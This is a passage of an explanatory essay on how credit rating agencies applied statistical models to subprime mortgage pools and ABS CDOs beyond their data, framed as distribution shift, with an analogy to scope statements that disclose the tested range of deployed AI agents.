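# Rating Models and Instruments They Were Not Built For: Detecting and Disclosing Novelty in Deployed Agents

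## Credit ratings, structured finance and distribution shift

A credit rating is a published grade of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue most of the world's ratings. The scale runs from AAA (Aaa at Moody's) down through AA, A and BBB to C or D. Investors call ratings of BBB and above investment grade, and anything lower junk.

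For most of the twentieth century, credit rating agencies graded companies and governments, and they had decades of defaults to learn from. Between about 2000 and 2007, they also used statistical models to grade large numbers of securities that banks made from home loans. Many of these securities, and many of the underlying loans, had little or no history. The agencies gave most of the securities the top grade without warning that the models relied on data from different loans or different instruments. Mass downgrades began in July 2007, and a financial crisis followed.

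The discussion below focuses on three instruments: pools of subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit histories; the collateralized debt obligations that banks built from the riskier layers of those pools; and the constant proportion debt obligation, a leveraged note introduced in 2006. The episode is unusually well documented because official inquiries later obtained the agencies' internal emails and records. It raises a question that applies well beyond mortgages, namely what the people responsible for a model should do when a case may be unlike anything its builders had data on.

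### What a rating means and who pays for it

Moody's bases its letter ratings on expected loss, which is the probability that the borrower defaults multiplied by the share of the money that the lender then fails to recover. If a bond has a 1% chance of default and its holders would lose 40% in that event, its expected loss is 0.4%. *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, gives Moody's five-year benchmark for an Aaa security as 0.0016%, or $16 on an investment of $1 million. S&P's grades refer only to the probability of default, so the two scales do not mean quite the same thing, though investors mostly treated them as interchangeable.

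An expected loss that small is very hard to check against experience. With the same 40% loss in a default, an expected loss of 0.0016% implies one default in 25,000 over five years. Suppose an agency gives the top grade to 1,000 unrelated securities that are ten times riskier than that. The chance that none of them defaults within five years is still about 67%, against 96% if the grade is right. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that an Aaa rating is correct, and the grade has to rest on a model or a very long history of similar debts.

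The issuer of a security pays the agency that rates it. Until the early 1970s, agencies sold their ratings to investors by subscription. Subscribers could easily pass the ratings on to people who had not paid. Charging issuers solved that problem and made ratings public, but it also meant that agencies earned their income from the firms whose products they judged. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) likens this to one of the teams in a match paying the referee. Levin, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that investigated Moody's and S&P, reported that the three main agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex instruments. The agencies told Congress that they could manage the conflict. Whether it distorted the ratings is still disputed.

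Buyers had legal reasons to want high grades. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) explains that the capital banks, insurers and broker-dealers had to hold depended on the ratings of their assets, and that pension funds faced limits on what they could buy. An investor barred from holding junk-rated debt could not lend to a B-rated company but could buy a AAA security backed by loans to B-rated companies, and that security usually yielded more than an ordinary AAA bond.

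The US Recourse Rule of 2001 also made it more favorable for banks to hold the highest-rated layers of mortgage CDOs, according to Miller's *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis*. Under the rule, a bank needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of these securities, compared with $8 for every $100 of ordinary corporate loans.

The rule, however, treated AA the same as AAA. As Benmelech and Dlugosz observe, regulation explains why investors wanted high ratings but not why they wanted AAA in particular. Money market funds, for example, could hold any of the three highest long-term categories, and the default records of AAA and AA bonds barely differ. Yet issuers typically turned 70% to 85% of a deal into AAA securities and produced few AA ones. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that many investors used a rule of thumb that only AAA was riskless, and that issuers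 supplied what those investors wanted. If so, buyers were treating the letters as categories and paying little attention to the estimate of risk behind them.

### Pooling and tranching

In structured finance, an issuer pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers, called tranches, which it pays in a fixed order. Borrowers' payments go to the senior tranche first and then to each lower tranche in turn, while the lowest tranche takes the first losses. A residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS) is a tranche on a pool of home loans. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is built the same way from bonds or other debts, and an ABS CDO is built from tranches of RMBS or other asset-backed securities (ABS).

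The staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission used a pool of two bonds to show how tranching turns risky debt into apparently safer debt. Each bond defaults with probability 0.5. The junior claim takes the loss if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it is half as likely to fail as either bond. If the defaults are perfectly correlated, the senior claim fails with probability 0.5, so tranching has not made it safer than either bond.

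In the cases in between, where two bonds each default with probability p and their defaults have correlation ρ, both default with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The table applies this formula to the staff's bonds and to a pair that each default only 5% of the time.

| Default correlation | Senior fails (p = 0.5) | Junior fails (p = 0.5) | Senior fails (p = 0.05) | Junior fails (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
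| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.0975 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.0120 | 0.0880 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

In every row the two failure probabilities add up to 2p, so tranching removes no risk from the pool. Correlation only determines how much of that risk reaches the senior holders. The safer the bonds, the more the senior claim depends on the correlation. With p = 0.5, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.2 increases the senior claim's risk by a fifth. With p = 0.05, the same change makes it nearly five times as large.

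Default correlation is harder to measure than default rates. An analyst can count how many borrowers defaulted last year, but needs data from several bad years, in several places, to learn how often borrowers default together. American house prices had not fallen nationwide in the decades from which the agencies drew their mortgage data. Benmelech and Dlugosz name overreliance on models that missed economy-wide default correlation as a main cause of the ratings' collapse, though they describe their evidence for this as anecdotal.

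### Distribution shift

Every statistical model learns from past cases, and its builders have evidence that it works for cases like those. The range of such cases is the model's scope. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was built on and the cases it is now used on. Let x be the model's inputs (for a mortgage, these might be the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house) and y the later outcome, default or repayment. The past data have a distribution of inputs, P(x), and a relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), which gives the chance of default for a borrower with particular characteristics.

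Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a lender might have standard mortgages, of which 2% default, and riskier ones, of which 10% default. When 90% of the loans are standard, 2.8% of the pool defaults. If the lender moves to an even split, 6% defaults, although each kind of loan performs as it did before. A model that uses the loan types and their separate default rates predicts this correctly, but one that carries forward the old average underestimates defaults by more than half.

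The change in American mortgages was worse than a change of mix, because some of the new loan types had hardly any performance history. Levin's statement describes how interest-only loans, adjustable loans with a choice of monthly payment and other high-risk types displaced the traditional 30-year fixed-rate mortgage, whose default rate was 1% to 2%. The new types were expected to default more often, but nobody knew how much more. Even if the relation between inputs and outcomes is perfectly stable in such a case, an analyst cannot estimate it from data that contain no such loans.

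In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Many subprime borrowers could keep up their payments only by refinancing before a low introductory rate ran out, which they could do while house prices rose. Once prices stopped rising, lenders turned them away, and borrowers defaulted on the same kinds of loans that people with the same credit scores had repaid two years earlier. The imaginary lender's default rates might rise from 2% and 10% to 4% and 25%, and an even split would then produce 14.5% defaults, even though the loan files would look no different.

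Whether a change in the world is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on what the model takes as input. If the rate of house price growth is an input, a fall in house prices is a covariate shift, and a good model might cope with it if its data include some falls. If house prices are not an input, the same fall is a concept shift. This is one reason why an owner who has never written down what the model was built on will have trouble telling which kind of shift has occurred.

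An instrument can also be new because it combines familiar parts in a new way. An ABS CDO might hold BBB tranches from 100 different mortgage pools. Home loans, tranches, BBB grades and CDOs were all familiar in 2004, though CDOs had until then mostly held corporate debt or a mixture of assets. But nobody had observed how a hundred BBB mortgage tranches behave together in a housing slump. Checks that look at one part at a time will pass such an instrument, because the novelty is in how the parts behave together.

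These shifts need not do harm if someone notices them and tells the people who rely on the result. In the rating case, no one flagged the shift. A model returns a number for any input in the right format, and the agency's committee turns that number into a letter grade. The grade indicates how safe the investment is, but not how much evidence supports the grade. AAA on a pool of 30-year fixed-rate loans with a long record looked the same as AAA on a pool of loans that lenders had invented three years before, and the capital rules treated them alike. Out-of-scope confidence is confidence that a model or its owner states for a case outside the model's scope, and a reader cannot tell it from ordinary confidence by looking at the output.

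An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes several steps and uses tools to complete a task. It too can return a fluent result in the same form whether or not the case resembles those its developers trained and tested it on. Its users, like the investors, therefore cannot tell from the form of the result whether a case is new, so the people who deploy it, like the rating agencies, have to notice when a case is new and tell them.

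### The scale of the ratings and what became of them

Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of RMBS and $736 billion of CDOs from 2000 to 2007, according to the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Using Moody's database, Benmelech and Dlugosz show that the number of new structured finance tranches rose from 29 in 1983 to 9,353 in 2000 and 47,055 in 2006. Moody's gave an Aaa rating to more than half of the structured finance securities it rated.

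In July 2007, Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime mortgage securities within days of each other. Moody's turned to CDOs in October, when it started cutting the ratings of more than $10 billion worth. S&P acted on over 8,000 securities in a single day, January 30, 2008. It lowered the ratings of some and put others on watch for a possible downgrade, though Levin's statement describes them all as downgrades. Benmelech and Dlugosz count 36,346 downgrades of Moody's-rated tranches over 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them from Aaa. The average downgrade in structured finance was about two and a half steps on the rating scale in 2005 and 2006, and 5.6 steps in the first nine months of 2008.

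The top-rated mortgage tranches from the last years of the boom fared worst. Levin reports that by April 2010 the agencies had downgraded to junk 93% of the AAA subprime RMBS issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007. For securities backed by option ARMs, which let a borrower pay so little each month that the debt grows, he puts the share at 97% for the two years.

Holders of AAA mortgage securities lost far less than those percentages might suggest. A downgrade is a revised forecast, and the predicted loss may never occur. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tracked payments on privately issued RMBS up to the end of 2013 and found that the AAA ones had lost 2.3% on average. Subprime AAA securities did particularly well, and a small share of all the securities accounted for most of the losses. Ospina and Uhlig concluded that AAA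 securities were only modestly misrated.

Part of the explanation is probably how much protection the senior holders had. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012) report in *Collateral Damage* that losses in an average subprime pool had to reach about 23% before the AAA tranches lost any money. In pools of prime and near-prime loans, which the agencies considered safer, the threshold was about 6%.

Whether an average loss of 2.3% is modest depends on what it is compared with. It comes to $23,000 on $1 million, while the five-year benchmark for Aaa is an expected loss of $16. The comparison is a little unfair, because the payments ran for longer than five years and because an expected loss averages over many possible futures, while investors lived through one bad one. But even if the benchmark is several times higher over the longer period, the rating could be right only if a housing bust this severe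 was something like a one-in-several-hundred event. Few people who had looked at the history of housing markets outside the United States would have put the odds that low. So the AAA tranches of ordinary mortgage pools were mostly sound investments by everyday standards, but they fell far short of what Moody's claimed for them.

No such argument is available for ABS CDOs. Cordell and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, identified 727 publicly traded ones from 1999 to 2007, worth $641 billion at issue, and put total write-downs at $420 billion. Of these write-downs, 71% had happened by March 2011, and the researchers estimated the rest from the value of the remaining collateral. Senior AAA tranches lost 55% on average. Junior AAA tranches, which ranked just below them but had the same rating, lost 80% on average, and the median one lost everything.

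The two results are consistent, because when losses in a mortgage pool don't reach the senior tranche, its holders get their money back while holders of the thin tranches below it lose everything, and many ABS CDOs consisted largely of those thin tranches. Losses also varied with the year of issue. Cordell and colleagues find write-downs of 20% to 29% on the deals of 1999 to 2003, which mostly held a broader mix of assets, and 84% on those of 2007. The ten deals, out of 727, that reported no information about their assets did significantly worse than the others, and Cordell and colleagues remark that their buyers were probably relying on the ratings alone.

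The firms that had built and sold the instruments took much of the loss themselves. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that ABS CDOs accounted for $218 billion of the $520 billion that financial institutions worldwide had written down by early 2009, and that Citigroup alone had lost $34 billion on them.

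## Stating what the model was built on: subprime mortgage pools

Errors in rating mortgage pools carried over into the ABS CDOs built from them. The agencies rated the pools with statistical models, and the people who built those models knew roughly which loans they had used and which they lacked. They could have recorded this in a scope statement, a short document that lists the cases a model covers, the cases it doesn't and the errors its owner knows about, but investors received the ratings without one.

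### From loan data to a rating

In 2008, Moody's showed a New York Times reporter how it had rated a pool of 2,393 subprime mortgages with a face value of $430 million, or about $180,000 per loan. The example below uses a pool of that size to show the method, but its percentages are invented.

The bank that assembles the pool sends the agency a data file, called a tape, with a record for each loan. Frank Raiter, who headed S&P's mortgage rating group until 2005, wrote in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) that each record had 85 or more data points by 2003. These included the size of the loan relative to the value of the house and the borrower's FICO score, a standard American measure of creditworthiness. S&P's software rejected loans whose data did not meet its criteria, but nobody at the agency compared the tape with the loan documents. Issuers guaranteed that the data were accurate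 and promised to buy back any loan whose data were wrong.

The model then estimates each loan's probability of default and its loss severity, the share of the balance that the lender would lose in a default. If a $180,000 loan has a 15% probability of default and a severity of 40%, its expected loss is 6%, or $10,800. If the average for the pool is 6%, the expected loss on the $430 million is about $26 million.

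A pool's average loss does not show how much protection the senior holders need, because loans tend to default together when house prices fall. The model therefore needs a distribution of losses for the whole pool. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Key Excerpts from FCIC Staff Interview of Roger Stein* explains how Moody's produced one for subprime pools. Stein led the group that built the company's M3 Subprime model, which simulated 1,250 paths for the economy and calculated the pool's loss on each. Moody's took the worst of these losses and multiplied it by a factor greater than two.

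Suppose the worst loss is 10% of the pool and the factor is 2.2. The Aaa tranches then need credit support of 22%, meaning that tranches worth 22% of the pool must take losses before them. The other 78%, about $335 million, can be rated Aaa, subject to analysts' adjustments and separate tests of how the deal passes on borrowers' payments.

In 1996, Moody's published a detailed account of its method, which was to calculate the expected loss of each tranche and match it to a rating. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, part of a 2017 settlement with Moody's, the company stopped doing this in 2001. Analysts instead entered the pool's expected loss and the Aaa support into a spreadsheet-like "tranching tool", which used simple arithmetic to work out the smaller amounts of support needed for the ratings in between. The tool was meant to reproduce the ratings of the older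 model, but it did not calculate the expected loss of any tranche.

The tool also had a fixed rule that a tranche could be rated B2, a junk grade, if its credit support equaled the pool's expected loss, which is 6% in the example. Such a tranche starts to lose money as soon as the pool's losses exceed that level. Moody's staff understood that a B2 rating required more protection. Because the tool used the B2 level to work out the others, the error affected every grade below Aaa.

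Moody's did not publish another comprehensive method for mortgage securities until December 2008, although its 2005 code of conduct promised to disclose material changes. In the meantime, an investor who had read everything Moody's published about its method would have learned a calculation the company no longer used. In October 2007, one of its senior managers wrote that a colleague's first check had found the ratings to be four notches off.

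In S&P's mortgage ratings, people had little opportunity to overrule the model. The rating committee did not vote on the results, and the chair only confirmed that analysts had followed the steps. In corporate ratings, as Raiter describes them, a committee of analysts debated the case and its vote mattered a great deal.

### The loans behind the models

When Raiter joined S&P in 1995, it had no records of how individual loans had performed, although he had assumed that the rating agencies had enormous amounts of data. The first statistical version of its model, LEVELS, came out in 1996 and used data on about 250,000 loans, supplied by clients whose securities S&P rated. S&P later bought data from vendors, and a version that used about 650,000 loans followed in late 2002 or early 2003.

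How much a modeler can learn about a particular loan from the 650,000 depends on how many of them resemble it. Suppose an analyst sorts them by five bands of credit score, four bands of loan-to-value ratio, three levels of documentation, four loan types and ten years of issue. That makes 2,400 groups with an average of about 270 loans each, or about 14 defaults per group if 5% of the loans default. The groups for new products would be almost empty. A formula can still give an answer for them by assuming that each characteristic has the same effect in a new combination as in the old ones, but the modeler has no defaults to check this assumption against.

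S&P was meanwhile collecting a much larger set of about 2.8 million loans. By early 2004, Raiter's group had finished a preliminary analysis, which suggested that the model in use underestimated the risk of some subprime and some Alt-A loans. (Alt-A loans went to borrowers with better credit than subprime borrowers, often with little proof of income.) S&P did not adjust the model until March 2005, and to Raiter's knowledge it never introduced a version built on the 2.8 million loans. Management had turned down his requests for the money in three successive budgets.

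Raiter had reason to stress the budget cuts because he had run the group that suffered them, and he may not know what later versions contained because he left S&P in 2005. But an internal S&P email from March 2005 supports the main point. According to the exhibit list in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the email's writer said S&P had known "for some time" that it required too little protection for the B and BB grades in subprime pools and for the B, BB and BBB grades in Alt-A pools. The email does not mention the AAA level.

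Moody's used more than 500,000 loans for M3, according to the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, and house prices rose by an average of about 4% a year across the model's 1,250 scenarios. That average mattered because many subprime borrowers depended on refinancing. Two years of 4% growth would raise the value of a $200,000 house to about $216,000, enough to refinance a loan for the full price, while a 10% fall would leave it worth $180,000, less than the original loan.

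Moody's introduced the subprime version of M3 only in September 2006, when most of the subprime securities that later failed already had ratings. When the Commission's staff interviewed Stein in 2010, he said a modeler can rely on historical data alone if the data are plentiful and cover several economic cycles, the model completely describes the problem, and the world will not change materially. He did not think his team had believed that any of these conditions held.

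Moody's therefore adjusted the model until its losses matched the views of the company's mortgage analysts. The unadjusted losses were too low, even on average. One important change lowered the assumed rate of early repayment and made it less sensitive to rising house prices. A repaid loan cannot default, so fewer early repayments mean more defaults. Moody's also used analysts' opinions to set the factor by which it multiplied the worst scenario because, in Stein's words, "the historical data provided no guidance".

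Using judgment where data are lacking is reasonable, and in this case it made the ratings stricter than the historical data alone would have. But investors could not tell how much of an Aaa rating came from loan records and how much from a committee's opinion about an event nobody had observed.

More loans would not have solved this problem either. Stein told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that when his team later added data from the crisis, the historical record still did not produce large enough losses in the worst cases. The 2.8 million loans at S&P might have corrected the estimates for products that had been sold for a few years, but they could not have contained a nationwide fall in house prices that had not happened yet. A scope statement has to treat these gaps separately, because an agency can buy the missing loan data but can only disclose that its data include no such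 fall.

### How lenders changed the meaning of the data

Even a large and up-to-date set of loans can mislead if lenders change how they choose borrowers. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that this happened in the subprime market. They distinguish hard information that a lender can pass on to an investor, such as a credit score, from soft information that an investor cannot verify. For example, a loan officer might learn in an interview that an applicant's job is at risk, or notice that an appraiser has inflated the value of a house.

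A lender that keeps its loans has good reason to pay for soft information, but one that sells them has much less, because investors will pay the same price for any two loans with the same hard information. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, but 80 of them have a 5% chance of default and the other 20, whom a careful interview would identify, have a 50% chance. A lender that interviews the applicants and turns away the 20 can expect 5% of its loans to default, compared with 14% for a lender that skips the interviews and lends to everyone, although the two lenders' loans look the same on the tape.

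This is concept shift. P(y|x) has changed because x leaves out something that lenders used to check. It is also an example of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a statistical relation estimated under one set of incentives may not hold under another. A model that prices loans from hard information alone adds to the problem, because lenders can safely neglect whatever it leaves out.

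Rajan and colleagues tested the idea on securitized subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2006, when the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold into securities rose from about 30% to almost 85%. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios should have explained more of the variation in interest rates if lenders were relying more on hard information. The two measures explained about 3% of the variation in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

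The researchers then built a logistic regression model of default, similar in approach to LEVELS but simpler. It converts a weighted sum of its inputs, z, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The inputs were the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan, any penalty for early repayment, and whether the borrower had fully documented income and assets. The researchers estimated the weights on loans from 1997 to 2000, when about 35% of subprime loans were securitized, and used them to predict defaults within two years on later loans.

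The model predicted too few defaults for every year from 2001 to 2006, and the gap widened over time. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, while the model predicted about 6%. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom soft information should matter most.

Falling house prices cannot explain why the model underpredicted defaults on the 2004 loans, because national prices did not drop below their level of two years earlier until August 2007. For the 2005 and 2006 loans, Rajan and colleagues re-estimated the model on all loans up to the year before, and then also added the actual change in each state's house prices over the following two years. The table shows how far predicted default rates fell short of actual ones, in percentage points.

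| Model | Loans issued in 2005 | Loans issued in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated on 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Re-estimated on all loans up to the year before | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Re-estimated, with actual later house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Giving the model actual future house prices removed about 40% of the remaining error for 2005 and 60% for 2006. The error left after that was still large, even though a forecaster in early 2005 could not have known future house prices or how loans made in 2004 would perform over the next two years.

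Two further comparisons support the explanation. When the researchers applied the same method within the earlier period, using data from preceding years to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero. From 2003 onward, the errors were much larger for poorly documented loans than for fully documented ones. Lenders made both kinds in largely the same areas, so local house prices and unemployment should have affected them similarly.

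They also considered whether cheaper funding had simply led lenders to accept riskier borrowers. In that case, interest rates for people with the same credit score should have become more varied, as lenders charged the riskier ones more. Instead, the rates became less varied, especially at low scores.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitization is the main reason default models failed. Using millions of loans made between 2004 and 2016, they found that the models were also very inaccurate on loans made after 2008, when the kind of private securitization Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. Machine learning methods failed as well. Kiefer and Mayock think the link between a borrower's characteristics and later events, such as a change in income or house prices, varies over time. Training on loans from a mix of good and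 bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for random forests, which average many decision trees.

The two explanations are compatible, since lenders' behavior could have made the early 2000s worse than an already unstable norm. For a scope statement, the studies' disagreement matters less than their shared finding that a model that fitted one period did badly in another, even though the inputs had the same names and units. The years the data cover therefore belong in the statement alongside the types of loan.

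### A scope statement for 2004

By spring 2004, S&P knew enough to write something like the statement below. The wording is a reconstruction, and only S&P could have filled in the counts.

| Item | Possible text |
|---|---|
| Use | Estimates losses on pools of US home loans and the credit support needed for each rating. |
| Data | About 650,000 loans. We have no loan-level performance records of our own and rely on outside suppliers. |
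| Loan types | For each type, the number of loans and defaults in our data. Types with few or no defaults, including some interest-only loans and loans with a choice of payment, appear on a separate list. |
| Years | No loans issued after 2002. |
| House prices | Our data include regional declines but no nationwide one. |
| Missing variables | How carefully the lender checked the borrower; whether the lender keeps or sells its loans; whether the borrower will be able to refinance; whether the firm guaranteeing the data could afford to buy loans back. |
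| Known errors | Our analysis of 2.8 million loans suggests that the model underestimates the risk of some subprime and Alt-A loans. We have not yet corrected this. |
| Never tested | A nationwide fall in house prices, or a sudden loss of refinancing, affecting many pools at once. |

Most of these items require no foresight. According to Raiter, S&P's modelers had already tried to fill some of the gaps by asking the company's economists for local economic indices and its corporate analysts for credit scores on the firms that guaranteed the loan data, but neither group had the staff to help. The guarantors included Countrywide, Washington Mutual and Lehman Brothers, which many people then considered too big to fail. If a guarantor collapsed, its promise to buy back bad loans would be worth little, so the risk of inaccurate loan data could not be separated from the risk that the guarantor would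 fail.

Some lines would have been harder to write. In 2004, for example, nobody had measured how much soft information lenders had stopped collecting, so S&P could not have quantified it. S&P could still have disclosed that its model had no input for this information and watched for signs that the gap was growing. One sign was already in the loan data. In the sample that Rajan and colleagues used, the share of subprime loans with little or no documentation rose from about 25% in 1997 to about 45% in 2006. In November 2007, S&P raised its predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60%.

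The agencies might reply that they warned investors in general terms about increasing risks in the subprime market and demanded more credit support as a result. But a general warning does not help an investor decide which of two AAA securities was rated on less evidence. With the list of loan types, the investor could have compared a new pool's loan tape with the data behind the model and seen, for example, that 40% of the loans belonged to types with almost no defaults on record.

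It is less certain that such a statement would have prevented the losses. Raiter believes that the version built on 2.8 million loans would have made the worst pools unprofitable to securitize, which is plausible for the lower tranches. But a statement alone would not have changed the required support. Its effect would have depended on investors reading it, and many of them bought AAA securities so that they would not have to study the loans. The case for publishing it anyway is that regulators, competitors and the agency's own staff could also have used it, and that an error recorded in public is harder to leave uncorrected for a year.

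### The same statement for an agent

An agent needs a similar statement that also lists its tools and the date its training data end. For an imaginary agent that helps a fund trade bonds, it might read as follows.

> This agent reads company filings and price data and proposes trades in US dollar investment-grade corporate bonds. A person approves every order. Its language model has a training cut-off of January 2026. We tested the agent on 300 past decisions from 2021 to 2025, whose outcomes may appear in the model's training data, and on 40 decisions from after the cut-off. In the tests, it used the same filings search, price feed and spreadsheet tool it uses now. In 4 of the 40 recent cases, it was wrong about which creditors would be paid first. We have never tested it on convertible bonds, on bonds in other currencies, on types of security that first appeared after January 2026, with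 a faulty price feed, or during a market freeze.

The split between the 300 decisions and the 40 matters because a language model may have read about what happened next. If its training data include news of a company's bankruptcy in 2023, a good answer to a test question set in 2022 may reflect memory instead of judgment. Modelers could avoid this problem with the mortgage models by leaving later loans out of the data. For an agent, cases from after the cut-off give much cleaner evidence, but there are usually few of them. Four errors in 40 is a 10% error rate, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%.

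An agent's training cut-off still matters when it has a search tool. The agent can find a description of a security created after the cut-off and may write about it fluently, but the developer has no evidence of how well it judges the security until someone tests the agent on it. Changing a tool can also take the agent outside its tested range, even if the language model stays the same, so the statement records which tools the testers used.

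The problem that Rajan and colleagues identified could also recur with agents. If many funds let agents read company filings, companies will have a reason to write filings that agents interpret favorably. The text would then be a poorer guide to a company's finances than it was in the test cases. The agent's owner can list this as a condition under which the test results would no longer hold, much as S&P could have listed a rise in the share of loans that lenders sold.

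Developers of language models already publish part of what such a statement requires, in documents usually called model cards or system cards. In 2025 and 2026, these documents have commonly included a training cut-off, a broad description of the training data, and results on named benchmarks and safety tests. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has also required providers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on those models information about their intended tasks and training data, with some exceptions for open-source models.

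These documents seldom cover a particular market or instrument, and they cannot cover tools and instructions the deploying firm adds later. Their descriptions of training data are also much less useful than a table of loans would have been. S&P could have counted its interest-only subprime loans from 2001, but no one can make an equivalent count for a model trained on a large part of the public internet. Even if the training data included many documents about convertible bonds, that would not show that the agent can trade them. The deploying firm therefore has to define the agent's scope mainly through its own tests and list the untested conditions itself.

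## Recognising a new instrument made of familiar parts: CDOs of mortgage securities

The analysts who rated ABS CDOs were well placed to catch errors in the mortgage ratings, because these CDOs were built from mortgage bonds. When an arranger, usually an investment bank, brought in a CDO of a hundred or so lower-grade tranches, the agency seemed to have everything it needed. Each bond already had a letter grade, analysts could use tables of past defaults to convert the grade into a probability of default, and they already used the agency's CDO software for corporate debt. They entered mortgage bonds where they had once entered companies.

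### Two groups, two methods

MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, traces this habit to how the agencies divided their work. MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, drew on trade documents and 87 interviews, most of them oral histories, with bankers, modelers, raters and regulators. He did 29 of the interviews before the crisis, so hindsight did not affect them. His agency contacts were mainly CDO specialists, and his account has less detail on the mortgage analysts' side.

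All three agencies had one group for mortgage and other asset-backed securities and another for CDOs. The mortgage group assessed how bad a slump each tranche could withstand. S&P required an AAA tranche to survive defaults on the scale of the Great Depression, and lower-rated tranches to survive milder slumps. The mortgage analysts rarely put a number on correlation, because a slump scenario already has many borrowers defaulting together. The CDO group started from a default probability for each bond and estimated how likely many were to default at once, which requires an explicit correlation.

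An ABS CDO passed through both the mortgage group and the CDO group, and information was lost between them. A BBB grade from the mortgage group meant roughly that the bond would survive a moderate housing slump but fail in a severe one, so a severe slump would make the BBB tranches of many pools fail together. The CDO group turned the grade into a probability of default, which in S&P's software was 0.488% over three years for BBB asset-backed securities. That figure is the chance that one bond fails, and it doesn't show that the other 99 bonds in the CDO would fail in the same circumstances.

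The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) found the same division at Moody's. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of its 2011 final report, the agencies never examined the mortgages underlying the securities. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (Barnett-Hart, 2009), a Harvard undergraduate thesis built on data from 735 ABS CDOs, recounts testimony by Raiter, the former head of S&P's mortgage group. He had asked for loan tapes to grade bonds for a CDO. S&P's head of CDO ratings called any such request "TOTALLY UNREASONABLE!!" and told him to find a way to produce an estimate. When only a rival agency had graded a bond, analysts often took the rival's grade and lowered it by a notch.

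MacKenzie calls the ABS CDO an "epistemic orphan", at the edge of both groups' expertise. Around a dozen textbooks and hundreds of technical papers covered correlation in corporate CDOs. For ABS CDOs, he found no textbook and only three papers, all from 2007 and 2008 and by the same two researchers.

### Where the correlation came from

S&P released its CDO Evaluator software in November 2001. Its earlier rule for concentrated pools was that if one industry made up more than 8% of a corporate CDO, analysts lowered the grade of every debt from that industry. Evaluator's designers chose a correlation of 0.3 for two companies in the same industry partly because it gave results similar to the old rule. S&P then used the same 0.3 for two asset-backed securities from the same sector, such as two subprime mortgage bonds, and 0.1 for two from different sectors.

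MacKenzie's sources disagree about whether S&P estimated the second 0.3 from data. An account published in 2004 suggests it did. One of his interviewees said the modelers tried, found too few defaults for a reliable estimate, and chose 0.3 partly to be consistent with the corporate figure.

Analysts of corporate debt could estimate correlation from stock prices, past clusters of defaults, or the prices of traded credit indices. Mortgage bonds had no stock prices, hardly any defaults, and no comparable index until February 2007. Moody's acknowledged the difficulty in an early explanation of its method. Gary Witt, who had managed a CDO team there, told the FCIC that the company set its correlation assumptions by asking analysts in each group how related they thought the securities were, and in that sense "made them up".

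*Statement of Gary Witt* (Witt, 2010) lists a method for CDOs of mixed assets that Moody's published in September 2000 and a revision of its correlations from June 2005. Moody's based the revised figures on its own upgrades and downgrades in years when house prices rose and few borrowers fell behind. The baseline correlation between two US subprime bonds was 0.22, and analysts added 0.1 if both came from the same year. The FCIC found that Moody's ended up treating two mortgage securities as less correlated than two securities backed by car loans or credit cards. Fitch used a correlation of about 0.55 for subprime, based on judgment, but its software simulated each year separately, which offset much of the difference from Moody's.

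In 2001, a correlation of 0.3 between bonds in the same sector could seem cautious. One estimate from mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 put the correlation of losses between pairs of pools at 0.06, although whole pools are a poor guide to their thin BBB layers. Critics of Evaluator at the time objected to its assumption that companies in different industries were uncorrelated. Early ABS CDOs also held a mixture of assets, so the within-sector correlation mattered less. In a pool split evenly among five sectors, about four pairs of bonds in five come from different sectors, and the average correlation is about 0.14, compared with 0.3 in a pool drawn from one sector.

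The pools then became less varied. In Barnett-Hart's data, assets such as car loans, credit card debt and aircraft leases fell from 80% of the average ABS CDO in 2000 to 28% in 2004, while mortgage securities of less than prime quality rose from 5% to 35%. By 2004, deals with three-quarters or more in subprime were common, according to MacKenzie. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that in deals from 2005 to 2007, about 75% of the collateral traced back to mortgages from 2005 and 2006. A previously minor input with little evidence behind it now determined most of the result.

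### Diversification counted twice

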